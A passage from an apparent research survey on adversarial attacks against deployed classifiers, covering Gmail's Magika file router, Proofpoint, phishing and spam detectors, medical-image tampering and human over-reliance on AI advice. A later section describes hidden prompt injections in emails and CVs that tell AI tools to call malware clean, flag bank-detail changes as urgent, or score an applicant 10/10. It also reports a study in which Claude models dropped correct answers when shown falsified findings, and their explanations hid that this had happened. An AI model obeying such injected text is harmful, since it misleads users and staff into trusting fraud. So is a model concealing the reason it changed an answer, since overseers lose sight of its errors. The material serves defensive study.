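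Outsiders don't normally see an email's headers after it reaches someone else's mail server. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explained that these headers could leak through bounce messages, the automatic replies that some customers' servers send when an address doesn't exist. It advised customers to have the product reject mail to nonexistent addresses earlier, and said they could also switch off the header that carried the scores. Neither step changes the model, and unlike Cylance's patch, both required customers to act.

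Proofpoint rated the flaw as low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine did not look for viruses or malware. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also had a second engine, which learned in real time and scored mail differently for each recipient. In 2003, Paul Graham had credited the same kind of variation between recipients with protecting his filter.

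For these reasons, a copied model will probably go out of date quickly and work less well for some recipients than for others. This is consistent with the reported bypass, because an intermediate score can still influence the final decision. Neither the official record nor Proofpoint gives a number of emails or a success rate, so the case shows only that the attack was possible.

### Gmail's file router

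The most detailed public test of a product in service concerns Magika, a neural network developed at Google that identifies file types. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive for Gmail, so it first checks a file for signatures of known malware, then uses Magika and other tools to identify the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

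Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this step in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The team, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, had Gmail's permission. They had white-box access to Magika because Google had published the model and Gmail used the same parameters.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence the label, tries other values for them, keeps the change that pushes Magika furthest from the right answer, and repeats. The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. On 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, changing 5 bytes fooled it 90 per cent of the time.

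To keep the files working, the team next restricted the attack to bytes that a program ignores or treats as plain text, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. They tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the usual format for Linux programs. With 13 changed bytes, the attack fooled Magika on 90 per cent of the files, and with no limit it always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

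Thirteen bytes is under 1 per cent of what Magika reads, and a far smaller share of a large file. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because changing 1,000 bytes is hardly more work than changing 13. Nasr and colleagues make this point, and use the number mainly to compare defences. Their check that malicious files still did harm after being changed covered only the files in their demonstration, not every format.

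### One PDF through Gmail

The 90 per cent figure is Magika's error rate under attack. The team also tested whether a wrong label could get malware through Gmail as a whole. They sent one malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that Gmail's signature check wouldn't stop it. They removed the ".pdf" extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. They also altered the file to fool both Magika and traditional file-type tools.

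The missing extension also makes the attack less useful. The PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can recognise a file's type from its contents. On other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension, and some people would be wary of a file without one.

The demonstration can't establish a success rate, because one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 2.5 per cent even if the PDF had been chosen at random. The account of the demonstration also gives no result for the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unaltered, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from fooling Magika and how much from choosing a file that scanners tended to miss. The demonstration does show that Gmail's other checks did not always correct for an error by the router.

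Removing Magika wouldn't have been a good remedy. Google had reported that Magika identified file types 12 per cent better than the earlier rules, by a standard measure of accuracy, and that this let Gmail send 11 per cent more files to its specialised document scanners. Going back to the old rules would have made this attack harder, but it would also have let more ordinary malware avoid those scanners.

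### Keeping the model secret

Google's simplest option was to leave the public model unchanged and use a different, secret one in Gmail. The attacker would then have to rely on transfer. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the secret model different, assuming that the attacker knew the method and could collect similar training data.

| How the secret model differs | Attacker's surrogates | Attack success rate |
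|---|---|---|
| No difference (white-box attack) | None needed | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| Retrained from a different random start | One | 35% with 10 bytes |
| Retrained from a different random start | Many | Close to the white-box rate |
| Reads different parts of the file | Up to 4,096 | Above 90% |
| Scrambles the bytes with a secret key | 512 | 20% with 50 bytes |

Retraining the model sharply reduced the attack's success rate when the attacker had only one surrogate model, but an attacker with enough computing power can train more. Changing the network's architecture or which parts of the file it read gave similarly limited protection. When the model read different parts of the file, an attacker could save effort by sending test files to work out roughly which parts those were.

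In another defence, the team trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the secret model's. This lowers the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, which Demontis and colleagues used to explain why attacks transfer. An attacker could respond by training several more models in the same way. Adversarial training resisted small changes but reduced accuracy on ordinary files too much.

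The defence Gmail adopted uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in repeated rounds with a secret key. The software divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round before passing it to the model. Google trains the model on bytes scrambled with the same key, so the model can still learn what each file type looks like. An attacker without the key has to train surrogates on bytes scrambled differently, and a change that fools the surrogates has an unpredictable effect on Gmail's model.

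More rounds would hide more from the attacker, but they would also hide patterns the model needs, lowering its accuracy. A single round adds less than a microsecond per file.

The remaining 20 per cent success rate applies to an attacker who is allowed to change 50 bytes, but most common file formats have more than 1,000 alterable bytes near the start. With enough changes, even random ones sometimes fool the defended model. Some of the 20 per cent may therefore be ordinary error rather than transfer, though an attacker benefits either way.

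An attacker can also send more than one file. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 49 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower because attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since some files are probably much harder to disguise than others. The rate also covers only transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who could query the defended model directly did better, and one who obtained the key could still mount a white-box attack.

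The researchers said they wanted to stop the router from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, a more modest aim than building a secure classifier. They disclosed the attack to the Gmail team, which deployed the new version. They report that none of their attacks still works against it. They published the code for the defence and kept the attack code private.

### Comparing the tests

| Product | What the attacker had | Number of samples | Test of the whole product | Vendor's fix |
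|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's phishing filter | The filter itself, inside the browser | 100 pages, then 305 | In 2016, altered pages opened in Chrome | None recorded |
| BitDefender TrafficLight | Altered pages made on Google's filter | 32 pages | Yes, as a browser add-on | None recorded |
| Cylance | The installed product and its scores | 384 files | Some altered files ran on protected machines | Automatic patch to the model and feature extraction |
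| Proofpoint | Scores in email headers | Not in the official record | A reported bypass, without a rate | Advice to customers on settings |
| Gmail | A public copy of the router's model | 1,130 files for the router, one for Gmail | One PDF | A secret model with keyed scrambling |

There is less evidence from tests that come closer to measuring harm. The tests with large samples measured how one model behaved. The tests of whole products used far fewer inputs or did not report how many they used, and none measured whether a real victim lost a password or had a computer infected. The test of 100 altered pages in Chrome came closest, but those were new pages on the researchers' own server, whereas a phishing page in use would attract reports and Google could then add it to its list of known sites.

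Nearly all of these attacks also started from something the vendor had supplied. Google and Cylance had shipped their models to users, Proofpoint had disclosed scores, and Gmail relied on a model that anyone could download. Only the attack on TrafficLight worked without inside information about the target, and it depended on free access to another company's filter. The high success rates in this group are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks would work on products whose vendors disclose less.

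All five products are in security. The closest equivalent in finance is Ghamizi and colleagues' attack on a bank's overdraft model, which they carried out on a laboratory copy.

### Which tests get published

Published tests tend to overstate how often attacks succeed. Researchers who break a well-known product can publish a paper or give a conference talk, but those who fail have much less to publish, partly because the failure may only mean that the attack was weak. Suppose 20 teams each test a different product and four succeed. If only those four publish, readers see four successes in four tests, when the true rate was one in five. Vulnerability databases add to this effect because they exist to record flaws.

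Which products researchers test depends partly on which ones they can access. Lei and colleagues considered nine phishing detectors from universities and companies. Only Google's filter was both accessible and able to provide the scores they needed, and TrafficLight was the only other one they managed to test. Skylight Cyber chose Cylance partly because it was publicly available. Products that are hard to examine may be more secure, or they may have the same weaknesses but nobody outside the company can find them.

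Attacks that partly fail are sometimes reported. PromptRiskDB includes a case in which attackers fooled a model that recognises imitations of a brand's appearance, but other parts of the same phishing detection system still caught the pages. If the researchers had tested only that model, they would have counted the attack as a success. Lei and colleagues got none of their white-box pages past TrafficLight, but that failure is on record only because they reported it alongside two attacks that worked.

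Successful attacks may also go unreported. A company that finds a weakness in its own product can fix it without telling anyone, and a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it secret. The published cases therefore can't show how often products fail, and they may make the problem look either larger or smaller than it is.

A fairer estimate would require researchers to choose the products first and publish every result. *Beyond the Hype* did something close to this with ordinary files. Because commercial malware detectors had received so little scientific testing, it evaluated four prominent ones on the same 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. Using the same design with perturbed files would show what share of the products the attacks defeat, provided that the researchers also reported the products that withstood them.

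## From a wrong label to an operational failure

A phishing page that gets past a filter causes a loss only if the rest of the attack succeeds. The victim has to open the link, believe the page and type in a password. The phisher then has to use the password before the victim changes it, and may also need a code from the victim's phone.

In healthcare, a wrong label first affects a report. A radiologist who reads the same scan may disagree with the model, and the doctor who decides on treatment also has the patient's symptoms, earlier scans and other tests. A false finding of cancer will often lead to a biopsy, which exposes the error but puts the patient through a needless procedure. A missed cancer is harder to correct, because doctors don't normally order a biopsy when a scan looks healthy.

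Once a fraudulent payment is approved, the money may be gone within seconds. The customer may report the fraud, and the bank can try to reverse the payment or ask the receiving bank to return it, but recovery is much less likely if the thief moves the money on quickly. Refunding the customer only shifts the loss to the bank or the merchant.

The loss from N attempted thefts is roughly

loss = N × m × L × (1 − r)

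where m is the share of attempts that the system misses, L is the amount taken each time and r is the share of the money that the bank recovers. Suppose a thief makes 1,000 attempts at 400 euros each, the system misses 10 per cent, and the bank recovers 30 per cent of the money. The loss is 28,000 euros. Now suppose a perturbation raises the miss rate to 50 per cent. If the altered payments also look so ordinary that customers notice them late and the bank recovers only 10 per cent, the loss is 180,000 euros. If the thief instead had to cut each payment to 40 euros to evade the model, and the bank still recovers 30 per cent, the loss is 14,000 euros, half of what it was without the attack. A test of the classifier alone would report the same fivefold rise in missed fraud in both cases.

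### Layers that fail together

Most systems have more than one check. Suppose a mail provider examines each link's address, the page's code and a screenshot, and each check misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the checks fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, which is 10 out of 10,000. An attacker then finds one perturbation that makes two of the checks miss 90 per cent of attacks and leaves the third unaffected. The share becomes

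0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

or 8.1 per cent, which is 810 out of 10,000. A researcher who tested either of the weakened checks alone would report a 90 per cent success rate, about 11 times the rate for the whole system. But the operator now lets through 81 times as many attacks as before.

Multiplying the miss rates in this way is only correct if the checks are independent. In general,

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses) × P(C misses | A and B miss)

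where the vertical bar means "given that". If check B is a copy of check A, it misses everything that A misses, and even without an attack 1 per cent gets through instead of 0.1 per cent. If a single perturbation defeats all three checks on the same 90 per cent of inputs, the extra checks add nothing on those inputs.

Checks that use the same input often fail together. The phishing detector DynaPhish uses several neural networks, but hiding the logo from the first left the next with nothing to compare. Checks built on the same pretrained network, or trained on the same data, may share weaknesses that let an attack transfer between them. One component can also control whether another runs, as Nasr and colleagues found with Gmail's file router.

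An operator can measure how often checks fail together by running the same attacks through each one and counting the joint failures. If two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss about 10 of the same attacks. If both miss 60, the second check stops only 40 per cent of the attacks that get past the first, so its overall miss rate of 10 per cent is a misleading measure of the protection it adds.

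### Facebook's defences against spam

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defense. Much of the research on evading spam detectors instead assumes a single classifier that reads a post and immediately allows or blocks it.

| Layer | What it looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Actions by a program instead of a person | Scripts, bots, browser extensions |
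| Access | Permission to post that the sender obtained dishonestly | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Behaviour unlike that of normal users | Very fast posting, unusual patterns of contact with other users |
| Application | Content that breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech, gun sales |

The automation layer stops anyone who queries the system many times in a short period, as most black-box attacks do. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful in the application layer. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues add that few events reach that layer.

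A separate component then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times. The attack on phishing detectors that needed only about 30 queries per page relied on an exact score after every change. On Facebook, the attacker would get no score, and the response might come late.

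The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but doesn't block it, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. The layers are therefore dependent, but here that helps the defender, because an attacker who only just gets past one layer faces a stricter one next.

Facebook has also built a detector for abusive accounts that its other systems missed. *Deep Entity Classification* describes how the detector combines information about an account's direct and indirect connections. Spammers can rewrite their own posts, but they have little control over how their contacts' contacts behave. A perturbation that fools a content classifier is therefore less likely to fool this detector too.

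The description of the four layers is credible, since one of its authors works at Facebook's parent company, but it gives no miss rates. Apruzzese and colleagues say in a poster that only a small portion of malicious actions get through, and that these take huge effort. This probably applies best to mass spam. According to the paper itself, most violations in the application layer are likely to be small in scale and to come from real users. Someone who posts one perturbed image by hand from a genuine account gives the earlier layers almost nothing to detect, so the content classifier may be the only automated defence.

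### What users notice on a phishing page

When a phishing page evades a detector, the last check is the person looking at it. Yuan and colleagues ran two online studies, each with 235 people in the United States. Every participant rated 15 screenshots, eight of them phishing pages. One group saw unaltered phishing pages, while the other saw four that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four real ones that had evaded a security company's detector. The researchers also analysed participants' comments explaining their ratings.

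| Change to the page | Recognised as phishing | Comments that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Typos | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Images at the foot of the page | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password shown as the user types it | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| New background | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real evasive pages, exact changes unknown | 63% | – |

Adding images, visible passwords or new backgrounds fooled the detector and left users about as easy to fool as before. The difference in how many users were fooled, compared with unaltered pages, was small enough to be chance. Typos also helped pages get past the detector, but they cut the share of users who were fooled from 49 to 15 per cent. On these figures, a phisher gains from adding typos only if doing so more than triples the share of pages that reach users.

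Participants who often visited a brand's website were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence was the reason. One participant judged a fake Wells Fargo page to be real, saying they were a customer and had just checked their account.

The percentages don't predict how many people would hand over a password. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual. They also couldn't see web addresses or click on anything, so they lacked some clues they would have had at home. The comparison between types of change is more reliable, because these conditions applied to every type.

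### Scans that fool the model and scans that fool everyone

A clinician is a useful check on a diagnostic model if the attack affects only the model. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an image generator that rebuilds a chest X-ray from a noisy version of it. The attack adjusts the text input that steers the generator until a classifier misclassifies the rebuilt image. The AUC of one network for detecting partial lung collapse fell from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of these images.

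When the classifier had to recognise many diseases, the clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8 per cent of images. For the rest, the attack had apparently altered the visible signs of disease, so the clinician could not be relied on to correct the model. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

Other researchers alter the signs of disease on purpose. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained networks to add or remove lung nodules (small lumps that may be cancer) in CT scans. These are generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make fake images by competing with another that learns to detect them. "Adversarial" here refers to that competition, not to an attack on a classifier.

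The result differs from an ordinary adversarial perturbation because the attacker has changed the medical content of the scan. A model that detects an inserted nodule is correct about the image, but the image no longer matches the patient. Making the model more robust to small perturbations wouldn't help, and a better cancer detector might report the false nodule more often. The model and the radiologist also use the same altered scan, so it misleads both in the same way.

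Mirsky and colleagues gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two to seven years of experience, without telling them that 60 had been altered. The table shows how many scans led to the wrong diagnosis. The AI model had won a million-dollar competition in lung cancer detection.

| Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with inserted cancer | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
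| 30 with cancer removed | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 unaltered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologists then learned of the attack and looked for altered scans among 20 new ones. In the paper's results section, insertions still succeeded 70 per cent of the time and removals 90 per cent, but the introduction gives 60 and 87 per cent. Only ten of these scans were altered, so both pairs of figures are rough estimates.

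The radiologists in this study also agreed that a third of the inserted cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. In a separate test, the researchers intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network. The attack is therefore practical for an intruder with access to the network, but no patient in the study received treatment because of an altered scan.

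Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did much the same with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a model on the images from 80 per cent of the women and tested it on those from another 10 per cent. Of 363 images that the model had classified correctly, 251 (69.1 per cent) got the opposite label after they were altered. Removing signs of cancer changed the label on 42 of 44 images, and inserting them changed it on 209 of 319. The model separated apparent cancer from apparent health better in the altered images (AUC 0.94) than in the real ones (AUC 0.82), as one would expect if the alterations convincingly changed the images' content.

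Five breast radiologists then tried to tell altered images from genuine ones, before and after a training session with 100 examples. Each example showed a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between them.

| Years of experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After | Genuine images recognised, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
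| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years spotted more altered images after training but also rejected about half of the genuine ones, so they had mostly become more suspicious of all images.

Zhou and colleagues think hospitals might tolerate some false alarms to catch more attacks. Whether they would depends on how common tampering is. About half of the images in the study were altered. In a set of 10,000 mammograms with only one altered, the radiologist who spotted the most altered images before training would wrongly question about 600 genuine ones and still have a 29 per cent chance of missing the altered one. The radiologists judged only whether the images were genuine, so the study doesn't show how often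 they would have made the wrong diagnosis.

### Reliance on the model's advice

A clinician who sees the model's answer first is not an independent check on it, even when the scan is unaltered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale after showing them a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

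The effect on a system with two checks would be large. Suppose an attack makes a model miss 90 per cent of cancers, and a clinician working alone would miss 20 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss 18 per cent of the cancers. If the clinician instead misses 80 per cent of the cancers that the model missed, both miss 72 per cent. The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, since real products shouldn't be wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

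Other experiments found smaller or more uneven effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent, but didn't change the ratings of very experienced readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that readers of X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would reduce average accuracy only if it were wrong more than about three quarters of the time. A hospital could reasonably keep such a model, but an attacker doesn't need to lower average accuracy and can choose which cases the model gets wrong.

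*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person.

Wrong AI advice can also change the treatment a doctor chooses after reading an image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors categorised breast images and then chose what to do next. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they picked the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their plan to follow the estimate. A test that scored only their reading of the images would have missed these changes.

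A classifier's wrong label may be passed to another model. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then presented a false finding that contradicted the right answer. When the finding came from an image-analysis tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 83 per cent of its correct answers, while Claude Opus 5 abandoned one of 13. When the same finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, Opus 5 abandoned 10 of 13.

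The models' explanations almost never mentioned the disagreement. Most cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer, so a person who checked only the final explanation would see no sign of the error. The pilot was small, and the two kinds of finding differed in more than their supposed source, so it can't establish why Opus 5 relied on one more than the other.

### Missed fraud in the training data

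A successful attack can make the next one easier. Banks train fraud models on past payments, and a fraud that nobody reports enters the data as a legitimate payment. Suppose a bank sees 400 payments with a certain pattern in a month, and 100 of them are fraudulent. The true risk is 25 per cent, so a bank that flags anything above 20 per cent should flag them. If customers have reported only 40 by the time the bank retrains its model, the risk appears to be 10 per cent, and the new model lets all payments with that pattern through. This has the same effect as a poisoning attack, although the thieves were only trying to get their payments approved.

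Online platforms also have trouble getting good labels. Freeman's *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* lists this among the difficulties of using machine learning to fight abuse on consumer websites, along with keeping models from "forgetting the past". A model retrained only on recent attacks may no longer recognise an old one when it returns. Facebook's detector for abusive accounts learns from many imprecise automatic labels and a small number of careful human ones. If an attack has caused the automatic labels to be wrong, the human labels may be the only way to correct them.

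Human review works best on cases where the model is unsure. The commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sends uncertain pages to analysts, whose verdicts are used to improve the model. But a page that the detector confidently labels as legitimate never reaches an analyst. An attacker whose phishing page gets that label therefore avoids both the block and the review that might have helped the model detect similar pages.

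### Too many alarms

In July 2022, that detector sent 9,174 pages to analysts, or about 300 a day. An attacker could try to hide real attacks by adding harmless pages designed to get uncertain scores. Suppose the analysts can check 300 pages a day and normally receive 250, of which 50 are phishing. If an attacker adds 1,000 harmless pages and the analysts choose which pages to check at random, they will check only 24 per cent of the queue and find about 12 of the 50 phishing pages instead of all of them. The operator could shorten the queue by raising the threshold for review, but that would also leave some phishing pages unchecked.

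These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a recorded attack. Analysts who notice that the added pages are nearly identical can check one and dismiss the rest, so the attacker would have to vary them. The attack would also cost more against a bank, since each suspicious payment needs a working card or account.

Changing how a hospital uses a model can increase the review load even without an attack. When an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, 38 per cent more cases needed further discussion, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Another evaluation found a rise of 11 per cent, although people did 41 per cent fewer readings overall. An intruder could cancel out that reduction by making many healthy scans look suspicious. The universal pattern that made a skin model label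 94 per cent of images as melanoma would be too crude for this, because staff would soon notice that nearly every patient seemed to have cancer. They would probably switch the model off and then have to read every image without it.

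## Attacks observed in the field and reports from practitioners

In July 2022, a security company's detector sent 9,174 pages to its analysts. These pages are a rare record of how real phishers get past a deployed model. Apruzzese and colleagues studied them after a research seminar that month, where several people from industry had said that "real attackers guess". Before that, the researchers had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example or an attack that computed gradients.

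### Phishing pages in the analysts' queue

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector at a large security company, which also leaves pages with middling scores to analysts. Users can still open these pages while they await review, which gives the phisher some time.

Most of the July 2022 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a model can fail on such pages even if nobody has tried to fool it. From the remaining pages, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 evasive ones and found decades-old tricks that require no gradient or surrogate model. These included cropping, blurred logos and odd backgrounds, and some phishers had stretched the logo or changed the style of the company's name.

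The queue is a biased sample, though, because a page with a well-made perturbation might never enter it. Apruzzese and colleagues titled their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, but in their slides they are more cautious about whether real attackers do, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of confirmed phishing pages from late 2022 that had fallen into the same middle range. Most were so poorly made that people would probably have been suspicious. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. None of the 17 earlier user studies they reviewed had used pages that got past a deployed detector.

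A study of a much larger collection found similar results. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and tested detectors from the research literature on them. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent of the pages that imitated brands they covered. The researchers then examined 1,000 missed pages for each detector. For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35 and 76 per cent of these misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text.

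Ji and colleagues call these differences evasion strategies, but many could be accidental. An outdated logo was the most common visible difference for two of the detectors, accounting for 15 and 19 per cent of their misses. A phisher who copied an old version of a bank's website would include an outdated logo without meaning to. Phishers also had little reason to design pages to evade research models that probably protected none of their victims.

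Other missed pages had logos that looked genuine. One detector, Phishpedia, counts a logo as a match if its similarity to a stored logo is at least 0.83. Of 206 genuine-looking logos that it found but failed to match, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that these scores could indicate deliberate manipulation. In one imitation Facebook logo, they found changes in places that may affect the model but that people would be less likely to notice.

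These near misses are the best evidence of subtle perturbation in the phishing data, but that evidence is weak. Resizing, compression or a redesigned logo would also lower the score, and 0.6 is not very close to 0.83. The researchers didn't know which image each phisher had started from, so they couldn't subtract the original to see what had changed.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

Advertisers of pornography, gambling and drugs put a web address or contact details in sexual images, alter the images to get them past filters, and post them on social media. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched for such images among 4,042,698 pictures from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content.

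Their search tool, Malèna, first looks for text or a QR code. It then finds each person in the picture and checks that region separately, which reduces the effect of noise elsewhere in the image. Finally, it runs the whole image through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reports the image only if at least one of them misses it. The tool reported 4,353 images, or about one in 930. The table shows how the advertisers had altered them. The shares total more than 100 per cent because many images combined several methods.

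| Alteration | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Making the image transparent and laying it over another | 1.0% |

These perturbations look nothing like the ones in most laboratory studies, because the advertisers don't need to hide the change. Viewers only have to recognise the content and use the contact details. Advertisers applied the same idea to QR codes. ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes in the images, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the app that the intended customers use.

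All four detectors missed 35.6 per cent of the images. This figure is not the success rate of the alterations, because the tool had already discarded every image that all four detectors caught. In a separate test, 9 per cent of the images that the tool flagged were innocent, such as photographs of athletes. Any innocent images that remained in the collection would also have raised the figure, because a good detector should let them through.

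Yuan and colleagues themselves also altered 250 ordinary explicit images. Rotating the images by 45 degrees made them harder to detect, but rotating them 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. An advertiser could discover this by posting a few versions and seeing which stay up.

Advertisers whose images got past the filter could still lose their accounts. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the images, while 399 of 472 accounts on Weibo were still active. The images had passed automated checks on both platforms, so the difference probably came from how each platform dealt with accounts.

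The researchers also looked for images with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna could find such images, they made 200 with a strong gradient-based attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. This is more checking than most field studies do, but it tested only part of the search. A perturbation computed against one platform's filter might not fool all four detectors, and the researchers would then have excluded it.

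### Text aimed at language models

Attackers have begun to write text aimed at filters built on language models, which laboratory tests had already shown to be vulnerable to prompt injection. The table shows three cases that security companies found in real emails or malware.

| Company and date | What the attacker added | Intended reader | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, June 2025 | An instruction in malware to answer that there was no malware | AI-based security tools | None |
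| Sublime Security, May 2026 | A large amount of harmless text | AI-based email filters | None observed |
| Barracuda, October 2026 | Hidden instructions in a phishing email | AI assistants that summarise email | None |

One of the phishing emails that Sublime Security found contained an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel, in type too small for a person to notice. This is the old spammers' trick of adding words typical of legitimate mail, and it involves no instructions to the model. Luke Wescott, an engineer at the company, told IT Brew that there had been a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. The number of cases shows that phishers think the trick is worth trying, but it is weak evidence that the trick works, because hidden text takes almost no effort to add.

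The email Barracuda reported got past a filter for reasons unrelated to its hidden text. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), it came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass checks on the sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, which creates a blind spot for traditional email security. The hidden instructions were meant for an AI assistant, which might describe the email as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary if the recipient overlooked it. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

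The company also described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's bank details as an urgent task. In another example, a CV contained instructions for an AI screening tool to score the applicant 10 out of 10. The CV is the clearer attack on a classifier, because the tool's score determines which applicants advance. The invoice attack works only if an employee believes the summary and makes the payment. Mascellino reports no loss from either.

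Security companies are badly placed to observe successes of this kind because they mostly study the emails and files they catch. An email that fools both the filter and the recipient may never come to their attention. The lack of reported successes is therefore weaker evidence that the attacks fail than it looks. But the companies sell protection against these attacks, so they would have good reason to publicise any success they found.

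### Fraud and healthcare

The best-known case of fraudsters defeating a classifier is a tax fraud in China, in which criminals got past a face recognition check and issued false invoices. They turned stolen photographs into videos and fed these to the check in place of live camera footage. The model correctly matched the face to the person whose identity they had stolen, but the system failed to detect that this person was not in front of the camera.

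This case was impersonation with stolen data. In a perturbation attack, the criminals would have altered a picture of their own faces until the model took them for someone else. The difference matters to the operator because a model that resists perturbations would still have accepted the videos.

In card payments, most recorded evasion is trial and error. Some refused customers, for example, returned within minutes with a new card or device. A thief who lowers the amount after a refusal is looking for a payment the model will accept, but there is no sign in those records that anyone used a surrogate model or an automated search to find one.

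In healthcare, no well-documented attack with perturbed images seems to have come to light since Finlayson and colleagues warned of billing fraud in 2019.

### What incident databases contain

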